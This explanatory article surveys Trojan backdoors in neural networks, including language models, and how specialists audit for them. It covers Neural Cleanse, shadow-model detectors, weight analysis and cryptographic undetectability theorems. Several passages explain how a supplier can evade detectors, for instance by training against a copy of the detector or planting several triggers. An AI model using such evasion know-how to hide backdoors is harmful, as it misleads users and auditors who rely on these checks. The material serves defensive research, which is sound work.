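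The 850-year estimate applies when only the exact trigger has any effect, as with a password. Many triggers also work, fully or partly, when the input contains something close to them, which can make the search much shorter. If each correct token makes the target answer a little more likely on its own, a tester could find the best first token in 30,000 trials, keep it, and then find the second and third the same way. That would take 90,000 trials, or a minute and a half.

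Real searches are harder, but specialists use such partial signals in trigger inversion, the search for an input that makes a model behave as if the trigger were present. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a guided search recovered a three-token trigger in at least 24 of 30 runs on each model and dataset tested. Some Trojans are more exact. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching Trojan generally did not respond to phrases that resembled its trigger. The search space is too large for a user to find a trigger by blind guessing, but a guided search sometimes can.

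### Why reading the weights is unlike reviewing code

A programmer who wanted ordinary software to misread stop signs with stickers on them would have to write an instruction such as "if there is a yellow square on the sign, answer 'speed limit'". The programmer could disguise the instruction, but a reviewer who read through the source code would eventually reach it and could ask what it was for.

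A neural network contains no such line. Its weights are a long list of numbers, and a single weight means nothing without the others in the same calculation. The instruction about the yellow square exists only as the combined effect of many multiplications, most of which also help the model read ordinary signs. Reese and colleagues add that a large network with a simple task has many more weights than it needs. A Trojan can occupy some of the spare ones, and normal variation among the other weights makes it hard to see.

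Gu and colleagues found traces of their own Trojans. In the digit network, some of the filters in the first layer, which pick out small visual patterns, responded specifically to the trigger. In the sign network they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the sticker was present. They found these groups by comparing the network's average activity on clean pictures with its average activity on stickered ones, which a user who doesn't have the sticker can't do.

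They suggested that an inspector might instead look for parts of a network that stay inactive throughout testing, but these are weak evidence of a Trojan because untampered networks also have many of them. For example, Zeng and colleagues could silence 128 neurons in the final block of two untampered language models with almost no effect on their ordinary predictions.

Hong and colleagues think a neural network is better compared to a compiled program, which is software translated from source code into the machine instructions a computer runs. A company that buys such a program can scan it for known malicious code, but no automatic tool can find every possible backdoor. They expect the same of neural networks, because a supplier can set millions or billions of weights to any values. They argue that understanding what each connection does would not rule out a backdoor, because a connection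 with a useful purpose may also have a malicious one.

This second difficulty may be common in language models that picked up a Trojan from poisoned text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models whose developers had deliberately trained them to respond to harmless triggers. Its findings suggest that such Trojans may work through the components the model already uses for normal language. If so, there may be no separate, abnormal component for an inspector to find.

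A Trojan edited into a few neurons is easier to detect. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that examines only the weights, and in their test it flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the models without the edit. A user who ran it on 100 clean models would get about ten false alarms and would need another way to resolve them. The detector also looks for traces of only one method, and a user rarely knows which method a supplier might have used.

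### What malware scans and checksums establish

Users without expertise often rely on malware scans and checksums, two checks from ordinary software security. A malware scan can find harmful code in a model file, but not a Trojan in the weights.

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. If a single weight changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. A user can compare the checksum of a downloaded file with the one the supplier published to confirm that nobody altered the file on the way. This protects against an intruder who replaces a good model with a Trojaned one. But if the model was already Trojaned when the supplier calculated the checksum, the two codes will still match. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who publishes a Trojaned model can publish a valid checksum along with it.

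Users may not compare checksums in any case. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular source of downloadable models in 2017, they found 22 entries with no checksum. For one well-known image model, the published checksum did not match the file. They thought the uploader had probably updated the model and forgotten to change the checksum. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch.

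## How do specialists search a trained network for a Trojan?

An offline audit looks for traces of a Trojan in the network itself, so it does not depend on the trigger appearing in a test set. Specialists who audit image classifiers mostly use three kinds of method. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that makes the model misclassify images. Shadow-model detectors learn from example networks how a Trojaned model's outputs differ from a clean model's. Weight analysis looks for unusual weight values.

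The best-known versions date from 2019 to 2021. Researchers tested them on small networks against the attacks of the time, so their scores are out of date, but later tools build on the same ideas.

### Trigger inversion

Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pictures.

Suppose a yellow square makes the sign classifier read any sign as a speed limit. Changing a few pixels is then enough to move any picture into the speed-limit class. In a classifier without the Trojan, an auditor would have to change much more of each picture to get the same result. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test for Trojans. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that moves pictures from all the other classes into that class. A class that needs an unusually small patch is suspect.

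The program describes a patch by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the new colours, and a mask $m$, which determines how far each pixel takes on its new colour. The pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of a clean picture $x$ becomes

$$x'_{ij} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}.$$

Where $m_{ij}$ is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel completely. For a candidate target class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean pictures, the program then minimises

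$$\sum_{x\in X} L\big(f(x'),\,y_t\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}.$$

The first term falls as more of the altered pictures land in the candidate class, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of the pictures. At each step, the program calculates how a small change to each mask value and colour would affect the total, then moves them all in the direction that lowers it. This calculation runs backwards through the network's layers, so the auditor needs the weights.

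The auditor does not know which class the attacker chose and has to repeat the search for each one. The result is a list of mask sizes, or norms, one per class. To decide whether any is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse gives each class an anomaly index:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\,\text{norm} - \text{median}\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the norms from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed. The auditor flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. The norm must be below the median because an unusually large mask only means that the class is hard to reach.

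Take a classifier with ten classes and mask sizes of 100, 95, 110, 105, 98, 102, 97, 108, 103 and 20. The median is 101. The distances from it are 1, 6, 9, 4, 3, 1, 4, 7, 2 and 81, and their median is 4. For the last class,

$$\frac{|20-101|}{1.4826\times 4} = \frac{81}{5.93} \approx 13.7,$$

so the auditor flags it. The class with a mask of 95 scores about 1.0. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would have made the outlier look much less extreme, at about three standard deviations below the mean, because the outlier itself drags the mean down and inflates the standard deviation.

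Wang and colleagues tried this on six Trojaned models that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In the four models Trojaned by the BadNets method, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In two face models Trojaned by Yingqi Liu and colleagues' method, the patch appeared elsewhere in the picture and was less than a fifth the size of the real trigger. An auditor can therefore find a patch that activates the Trojan without learning what the attacker's trigger is.

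Neural Cleanse was less precise about which classes were Trojaned. In a face model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right one and 23 others. A normal curve would predict about 29 false flags among that many classes, although it flagged none in the clean version of the model.

### The cost of searching every class

Searching the face model took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 people. Larger face models, with 2,622 classes, could take up to 17 days. These timings are from 2019, and a modern chip would be faster, but doubling the number of classes still roughly doubles the work.

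Wang and colleagues shortened the search by stopping it early for every class, because the target class usually stands out after a few steps and the program spends most of its time refining the patches. They then completed the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random, which they needed to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This took 1.3 hours and still found the target, but it also wrongly flagged nine other classes.

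A later method, K-Arm, switches between classes during the search and spends more time on those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. According to Reese and colleagues, it cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class. Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, multiply the possibilities again, because a trigger could affect any of many boxes. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours on average to scan each detector. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for object detectors, cut this to a few hundred seconds.

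*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate searches with a single generator, a second neural network that takes a class number and some random numbers and produces a possible trigger for that class. The method needs no clean pictures, because the auditor first reconstructs substitutes by searching for inputs that the suspect model confidently assigns to each class. The generator then learns to make triggers that cause the model to assign at least 95% of these substitutes to the requested class, while a penalty discourages large triggers. The audit ends with an outlier test much like the one in Neural Cleanse.

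Building the generator takes time, so DeepInspect is faster than Neural Cleanse only when a model has many classes. Chen and colleagues found Neural Cleanse 1.7 times as fast as DeepInspect on a model with 10 classes and 1.2 times as fast on one with 43. DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast with 2,622.

The DeepInspect paper describes its method as black-box because it uses only the probabilities that the suspect model gives for each class. But both the reconstruction and the generator's training follow gradients, the slopes that determine which way a program adjusts its numbers. An auditor without the weights would have to estimate these slopes from many additional queries.

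### Triggers that the search misses

Neural Cleanse can miss large triggers because it looks for small masks. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on road-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Once the square was wider than 14 pixels (about a fifth of the picture's area), the target class no longer stood out. The limit depends on the task. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of a picture in the face model with 1,283 classes, but only 18% in the digit model.

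*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* makes the same point in a comparison of detectors.

This 2020 paper lists both Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect as dependent on trigger size. In Chen and colleagues' own tests on road signs, however, DeepInspect detected square triggers of every size they tried, while Neural Cleanse missed three of the sizes. They ran Neural Cleanse on reconstructed pictures to make the comparison fair, and report that the two methods performed comparably when clean pictures were available.

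An attacker can also hide one Trojan among several. If the last five masks in the ten-class example all measured 20, the median would fall to 57.5 and the median deviation would rise to 37.5, so each Trojaned class would score below 0.7. In practice, Wang and colleagues' test became unreliable when more than 8 of 43 road-sign classes had their own trigger. The searches still recovered the triggers, and an auditor could have noticed them by looking at the patches.

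The outlier test cannot work on a model with two classes. The two mask norms are always equally far from their median, so each class scores $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, however small its mask is.

The standard search finds nothing unusual when a Trojan is source-specific. If the sticker affects only stop signs, for example, no small patch sends every kind of sign to the speed-limit class. The auditor has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. Wang and colleagues caught a source-specific Trojan in a digit model this way, but a road-sign model with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs. The face model with 1,283 classes has about 1.6 million, and searching them all at 14.6 seconds each would take nine months. They suggested dividing the classes into groups to reduce the work, but left the evaluation for later.

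Finally, some triggers are not patches. A sepia tint, for example, changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no small mask with a fixed pattern can reproduce it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues found that existing inversion methods failed on such style changes because they assumed a fixed pattern. Their method also searches the features that the network calculates from a picture. This widens the search, but only to kinds of trigger that somebody has thought of.

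### Learning from shadow models

A shadow-model detector is a classifier trained to tell clean networks from Trojaned ones without searching for the trigger. To build one, the auditor trains many networks of both kinds for the same task as the suspect model, then trains the classifier on them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) called their version MNTD in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*.

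They trained 2,048 clean shadow models from different random starting weights, and 2,048 Trojaned ones. For each Trojaned model, a program chose the trigger's shape, position, colours and transparency at random, along with the target label and the share of training examples to poison. The variety was meant to keep the detector from learning to recognise only one attack.

The detector gives every model the same ten inputs and records its answers. A model with ten classes returns ten probabilities per input, so the detector receives 100 numbers and turns them into a single score. The ten inputs start as random noise. Training adjusts them together with the detector's own weights $\theta$ to solve

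$$\min_{\theta,\;x_1,\dots,x_{10}} \;\sum_i L\Big(D_\theta\big(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_{10})\big),\; b_i\Big),$$

where $D_\theta$ is the detector, $f_i$ is a shadow model, and $b_i$ is 1 if that model is Trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The inputs gradually become questions to which clean and Trojaned models tend to give different answers. They need not contain the suspect model's trigger.

Adjusting the inputs requires the shadow models' weights, which the auditor has. The auditor only has to run the suspect model on the ten inputs, so black-box access is enough if the model returns probabilities and not just a label.

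Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. MNTD averaged 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack, covering pictures, speech, electricity use and film reviews. Its lowest score was 0.89, on film reviews.

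Xu and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, which scored at least 0.90 on digits but only 0.54 and 0.57 on small colour photographs. Those two scores are barely better than guessing and far from the perfect separation in Neural Cleanse's original tests. The original tests covered six Trojaned models, whereas Xu and colleagues used hundreds for each task.

MNTD spends most of its time on preparation. Each digit model took about 12 seconds to train, so preparing the 4,096 shadow models and the detector took around 14 hours on one graphics processor. Checking a suspect model then took less than three milliseconds. If each shadow model took an hour to train, preparation would take more than five months on one processor. An auditor can train fewer shadow models, though, and Xu and colleagues still got good results on two picture tasks with 128 clean and 128 Trojaned ones.

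Shadow models can be less accurate than the model under audit, so an auditor with little data can use the method. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 2% of the original training data, and those for colour photographs were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the models under audit. But each new task requires a new set of shadow models, so a detector built for digits cannot audit a road-sign classifier.

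Performance also drops when the suspect model differs from the shadow models. For networks that tell dogs from cats, Xu and colleagues trained detectors on five network designs and tested them on a sixth, getting AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90. A supplier who has a copy of the detector can evade it by adding its score to the training loss. Trojaned models trained this way always passed. Choosing part of the detector at random for each audit raised the average AUC against such suppliers to about 0.89.

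### Reading the weights

Weight analysis can be done without any pictures and without running the model. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked only at the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. The network multiplies that row by the features $z$ from the previous layer to score the class. In most image classifiers, these features are never negative.

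For each training picture, the row $W_i$ belonging to class $i$ changes by

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the picture's label is class $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the model gave that class, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The change is positive only for pictures with that label, so the speed-limit row normally gains weight from speed-limit signs and loses it from others. But if a supplier puts stickers on every kind of sign and labels them all "speed limit", that row gains weight from the features of every class, and its average weight should end up unusually high.

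To test for this, Fields and colleagues averaged each row and calculated

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest average} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest average} - \text{smallest}}.$$

Suppose a model has eight classes. The speed-limit row averages 0.002, and the other rows' averages range from −0.010 to −0.004. Then $Q = 0.006/0.012 = 0.5$. This statistic is known as Dixon's Q, and 0.5 exceeds its published limit of 0.468 for eight values at 90% confidence, so the speed-limit class counts as an outlier.

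Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 Trojaned and 502 clean models from TrojAI. They report 98% detection with under 4% false positives on this set, but those rates are for triggers made of small coloured polygons, with a threshold of 0.38. For photo filters, they write that the method missed 2% of Trojaned models at a false positive rate of 9%, but their table gives 16.3% missed at the same rate. They chose these thresholds using the scores of the models they were testing. An auditor with a single suspect model has no such scores and must rely on the general tables or find reference models.

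The calculation assumes that the trigger works on every class, so it can't be relied on to detect a sticker that affects only stop signs. It also missed a Trojan in an age-recognition model, because the target row's average started so low that it didn't stand out even after rising.

Other methods examine weights throughout the network. The simplest treats all the weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ as one long list and calculates

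$$s = b + \sum_j a_j w_j.$$

A high score $s$ means that the model looks Trojaned. The hard part is choosing the coefficients $a_j$, which determine how much each weight counts and in which direction. The auditor cannot work them out from a single suspect model and has to learn them from reference models already labelled clean or Trojaned, much as a spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam.

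The reference models must also be comparable with the suspect one. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but moves its weights to different places in the list. One remedy is to sort the weights within each layer by size. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit models and from 0.44 to 0.90 for road-sign models trained from random starting weights. But sorting discards information about position. It lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of models that probably needed no realignment, because developers usually start such models from the same published network.

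Sometimes a few reference models are enough. Twenty gave an AUC above 0.95 on a simple clothing-recognition task. Larger networks, which have more spare weights to hide a Trojan in, require more reference models.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Clean data | Other models | Computing | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Labelled pictures | None | A search for every class, from about a minute to days in total | Balance $\lambda$, required success rate, length of search, threshold |
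| DeepInspect | Class probabilities, with gradients or many queries | None | A trigger generator, plus an image compressor for large pictures | Reconstructing pictures and training the generator | Generator design, balance of penalties, trigger-size limit, threshold |
| MNTD | Class probabilities | A small set for the same task | Hundreds or thousands of shadow models | Heavy preparation, then milliseconds per model | Network designs, range of triggers, number of queries, threshold |
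| Trojan Signatures | Last-layer weights | None | None, but references help to set the threshold | Very little | Threshold for $Q$ |
| Linear weight classifier | All weights | None for the check itself | Labelled clean and Trojaned references | Training the references, then very little | Layers to include, scaling, sorting, threshold |

The methods also give the auditor different kinds of evidence. A shadow-model detector or weight classifier gives a score, which a supplier can dismiss as a false alarm. Trigger inversion gives a pattern that the auditor can put on new pictures to show the supplier its effect. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then trigger inversion to investigate the suspicious ones. This saves computing, but misses any Trojan that the weight analysis fails to flag.

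## Could any auditor prove that a model is clean?

Researchers may be able to fix a detector that misses large triggers or triggers that work on only one class. Proving a model clean is harder, because the auditor must rule out every possible Trojan, including kinds nobody has thought of. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that for some models no practical test can rule out every Trojan.

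In their example, a bank hires a malicious company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to calculate a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. It then sells this service to applicants. The change to the application is the trigger, whereas the road-sign attacker used a visible sticker.

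To define "undetectable", imagine that an auditor receives either an honest model or a Trojaned one and runs a test $A$ that may raise an alarm. The Trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{P}[A(\text{Trojaned model}) = \text{alarm}] - \mathbb{P}[A(\text{honest model}) = \text{alarm}]\,\big|$$

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size $n$. A quantity is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every number $c$. An auditor whose test wrongly flags 5% of honest models will therefore flag about 5% of the Trojaned ones too.

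The proofs assume that certain calculations are too hard for any efficient program. Cryptographers rely on such assumptions throughout their field but have not proved them.

### A trigger that only the supplier can produce

The first theorem uses digital signatures, which are codes that show who approved a message. The signer calculates a signature with a private key, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

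The supplier adds a signature check alongside the ordinary classifier. The check tests whether some fine details of each input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the classifier's. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature by chance, so the Trojan leaves the model's accuracy essentially unchanged.

This works for any training procedure if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and they are enough to build digital signatures. An auditor with black-box access cannot tell the Trojaned model from the original, or even find one input on which they differ.

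Trigger inversion would fail too, because even an auditor who can read the weights can't efficiently find a working trigger without forging a signature. But the auditor might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide, so this theorem does not guarantee that the Trojan is undetectable to someone with white-box access.

The signature also prevents an applicant from working out how to alter a new application by looking at other people's altered ones, whereas anyone who sees the sticker on a stop sign can make another. Further training may not remove the Trojan either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can rewrite any network, at similar size and with one extra layer, so that its answers stay the same but standard training no longer changes its weights. However, a user who noticed that training had no effect would have reason to be suspicious.

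### When the auditor can read everything

The second theorem gives the auditor white-box access, but covers only a narrow class of models. These have one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that never change. Training sets only the weights $w_i$ of the last layer. One such model computes

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\theta_i(x)\Big),$$

where each angle $\theta_i$ depends on the input and on one set of random weights. A positive sum might mean "approve" and a negative one "refuse".

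A dishonest supplier generates the random weights with a hidden pattern, so that adding a secret vector to the input shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term in the sum changes sign, which changes the answer.

No efficient test can distinguish the patterned weights from ordinary random numbers. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, such as estimating the shortest distance between points in a regular grid with many dimensions. Anybody who could reliably detect the Trojan could also solve these problems, which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

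The auditor may examine the weights, the architecture, the training data and even the random numbers. The supplier can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers. A bank could guard against this by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a mathematical proof that the supplier used them in the agreed calculation. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training. The proof also helps only a customer who is buying computing power and can specify everything else.

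The theorem does not cover most models that people download, because it needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pretrained network's weights (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). In the cosine construction, the Trojan is hidden but gives its owner no special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an attacker without the secret key can efficiently find adversarial examples that are stronger than the supplier's Trojaned inputs.

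### Deeper networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box result with obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. They needed a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which no efficient test can tell two scrambled programs apart if the originals are the same size and always give the same outputs. They also assumed that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

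In their construction, the supplier adds a digital lock to the model before obfuscating it. The lock contains a number of $2\lambda$ bits, calculated from a secret seed of $\lambda$ bits, and an input that contains the seed opens it. For the proof, imagine replacing that number with a truly random one. There are $2^\lambda$ seeds but $2^{2\lambda}$ possible numbers, so the chance that any seed fits is at most

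$$\frac{2^\lambda}{2^{2\lambda}} = 2^{-\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 128$, this is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The lock then almost certainly never opens, and the model behaves exactly like an honest one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. An efficient test can't distinguish the random number from the calculated one either, so it can't distinguish an honest model from one whose lock the supplier can open.

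For a language model, the supplier might hide the seed in a pattern of deliberate typing errors. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable way of hiding it exists, and describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use in practice. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models, since the theorem shows only that the Trojan can be hidden among other obfuscated models.

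Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and cover networks with many layers. The first layer must use a fixed random matrix to compress $n$ input numbers to $m$. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

The supplier generates the first layer together with a secret vector $z$, so that $x$ and $x+z$ produce nearly the same output. In a demonstration with pictures of clothes, the network treated a picture of an ankle boot and its altered copy as more alike than two ordinary ankle boot pictures. Such a Trojan could cause a false match or hide a change, but it does not let the attacker choose any label they want.

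Here even unlimited computing power gives the auditor only a small advantage, of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, where the first layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, this is 0.1, before constants and logarithmic factors. The advantage is small because honest networks of this type also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. Nobody can find such pairs efficiently, but the dishonest supplier knows how to make them. Honest and dishonest networks therefore differ almost entirely in what the supplier knows, which no inspection can reveal.

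| Construction | Auditor's access | Models covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Black-box | Any classifier | The weights may reveal the check |
| Patterned random weights (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | White-box | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Does not cover ordinary pretrained networks |
| Obfuscated lock (Kalavasis and colleagues) | White-box | Networks that honest suppliers would also obfuscate | Obfuscation is impractical |
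| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | White-box | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Makes inputs look alike, without a free choice of label |

Bogdanov and colleagues also cite a 2026 method for planting trojans in pretrained image classifiers. Under the method's assumptions, no efficient test can detect the trojan. This work brings the theory closer to models in use.

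### Why ordinary Trojans may be easier to find

These worst-case results describe what a supplier with the right cryptographic tools could do to particular kinds of model. They do not mean that a BadNets model is undetectable, and the specialist methods in the previous section have found many such Trojans. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues expected that Trojans planted by poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

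*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a related limit on attackers. Suppose an attacker uses 500 examples, labelled as triggered or not, to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. A defender with 500 fresh examples labelled by the same rule can use the same training procedure to teach the rule to another model. The attacker therefore cannot teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from such examples.

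Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. Both stayed at chance level when the key was a random pattern that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This does not let an ordinary user find a Trojan. The defender needs white-box access and labelled examples of the trigger, and a user who had those examples would already know that something was wrong. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a Trojan exists. It applies only when the secret rule reaches the model through the labels of poisoned data, so a supplier can escape it by editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers.

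A Trojan without cryptographic protection can still be hard to find or remove. Reese and colleagues concluded from the TrojAI experiments that defenders who try to remove a known Trojan can reduce the threat, but can't be certain that the model is completely clean.

### Removing a Trojan without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes Trojans without detecting them, and compares it to washing hands without first checking for germs. The defence relies on prior knowledge of the task the model is supposed to perform.

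Suppose that a bank's model gives each application a risk score, and that the correct score is close to a linear function of the entries. A suspicious application $x^*$ may contain a trigger, so the bank does not ask the model about it. Instead, it chooses two random applications that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, at distances 6 and 8 from it. The model gives them scores of 30 and 26. The score falls by 2 per unit of distance, so the bank calculates the score at $x^*$ as

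$$30 + 6 \times 2 = 42.$$

If the supplier had arranged for the model to score $x^*$ at 5, that false answer would never enter the calculation. The supplier may have corrupted some of the other answers too, so the bank repeats the procedure with new pairs and takes the median. Each point, taken alone, must look like a typical random input, so that a model with good average accuracy will usually score it correctly.

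The method guarantees that the final score will be nearly the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier delivered, so the supplier can't use a Trojan to change the score much. The method needs only black-box access and no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of entries.

The method needs a very accurate model because small errors at distant points grow larger at $x^*$. In the basic version, guaranteeing an error below $\delta$ with $n$ entries requires a model accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. With 100 entries, guaranteeing a score to within one point requires a model that is usually accurate to within 0.0005 points. A second version reduces this growth in error but needs labelled examples and assumes that errors in the true labels are harmless random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues also extended the method to polynomials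 of degree $d$, where the error can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$.

For another group of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model, sometimes with much less computation than training a new one from scratch. For certain functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, this takes a number of steps that is a fixed power of $n$, while the known method for learning from random examples takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps.

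All these results require the task to have a known mathematical structure, and the proofs assume uniformly distributed inputs. A bank might have reason to believe that its risk scores are nearly linear, but nobody knows of a comparable structure for recognising a stop sign in a photograph.

### When a Trojaned input looks ordinary

A run-time check could defeat the signature-based Trojan because it examines each incoming input. An auditor can't forge a signature, but somebody who found the public key in the weights could use it to recognise every valid signature.

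Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied run-time detection as a game. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original model $f$. A random input $x^*$ from that source becomes the trigger. The attacker then produces a modified model $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the modified model with $x^*$, and must say which.

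Because $x^*$ comes from the same source as the clean inputs, it has no added mark such as a sticker. A check of the input alone can do no better than guessing, so the defender has to examine how the model processes the input.

With unlimited computing power, the best possible chance of winning is roughly

$$1 - c\,d\,\varepsilon,$$

and never less than one half. Here $c$ is a constant, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible combination. Defence therefore works when the Trojan affects far fewer than one input in $d$. Large networks can have a very high VC dimension, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

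The defender can win by recording the suspect model's answers on a small random sample and training a new predictor on them. The sample will probably miss the few altered inputs, so the new predictor will probably not learn the Trojan. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new predictors on the input in question, and blocks the input if the result differs from the suspect model's answer. This defense can be run efficiently for any type of model that an efficient program can learn from examples.

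Decision trees can be checked with much less computation. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that comes after 20 questions applies to about one input in a million. A Trojan that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a long series of questions, so the defender can block inputs that take unusually many.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can modify a general logic circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Since neural networks can imitate logic circuits, no efficient run-time check can be guaranteed to protect every network.

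A real supplier also has more freedom than the attacker in this game because it can choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues had to exclude that choice because a defender might otherwise have no way to tell which of two models was the original. Their positive results therefore do not guarantee protection against a supplier that picks a trigger and builds the model around it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a simpler run-time defence in 2022, which adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. If the true answers change smoothly from one input to the next, this neutralises triggers that alter the input by much less than the noise does. However, a supplier who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. The user could add more noise, but enough to mask a bright sticker might also make the stop sign unreadable.

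## Can a ready-made scanner audit a language model for a non-expert?

A scanner that took a downloaded language model and returned "clean" or "Trojaned" would spare its user most of the specialist work of an audit. Researchers published several such tools in 2025 and 2026, and some found most of the Trojans in their makers' tests. But the user still has to supply what the tool needs, such as the model's weights or a trusted copy of the original model, and somebody has to judge whether an alarm is real.

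### Why image methods do not carry over

Neural Cleanse relies on changing pixel colours in small steps. Text does not allow this, because there is no word halfway between "stop" and "sign". A program can still calculate how to adjust the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but the adjusted numbers usually match no word.

Searching every possible label, as Neural Cleanse does, is also out of reach, because a language model can answer with any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible seven-token answers is

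$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}.$$

In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to get around this by searching for the trigger and the attacker's answer together. The five existing search methods they adapted reached an average AUC of only about 0.61. On one model they had Trojaned themselves, four of the methods ended with a loss of around 4.5, although the real trigger and answer would have given 0.1.

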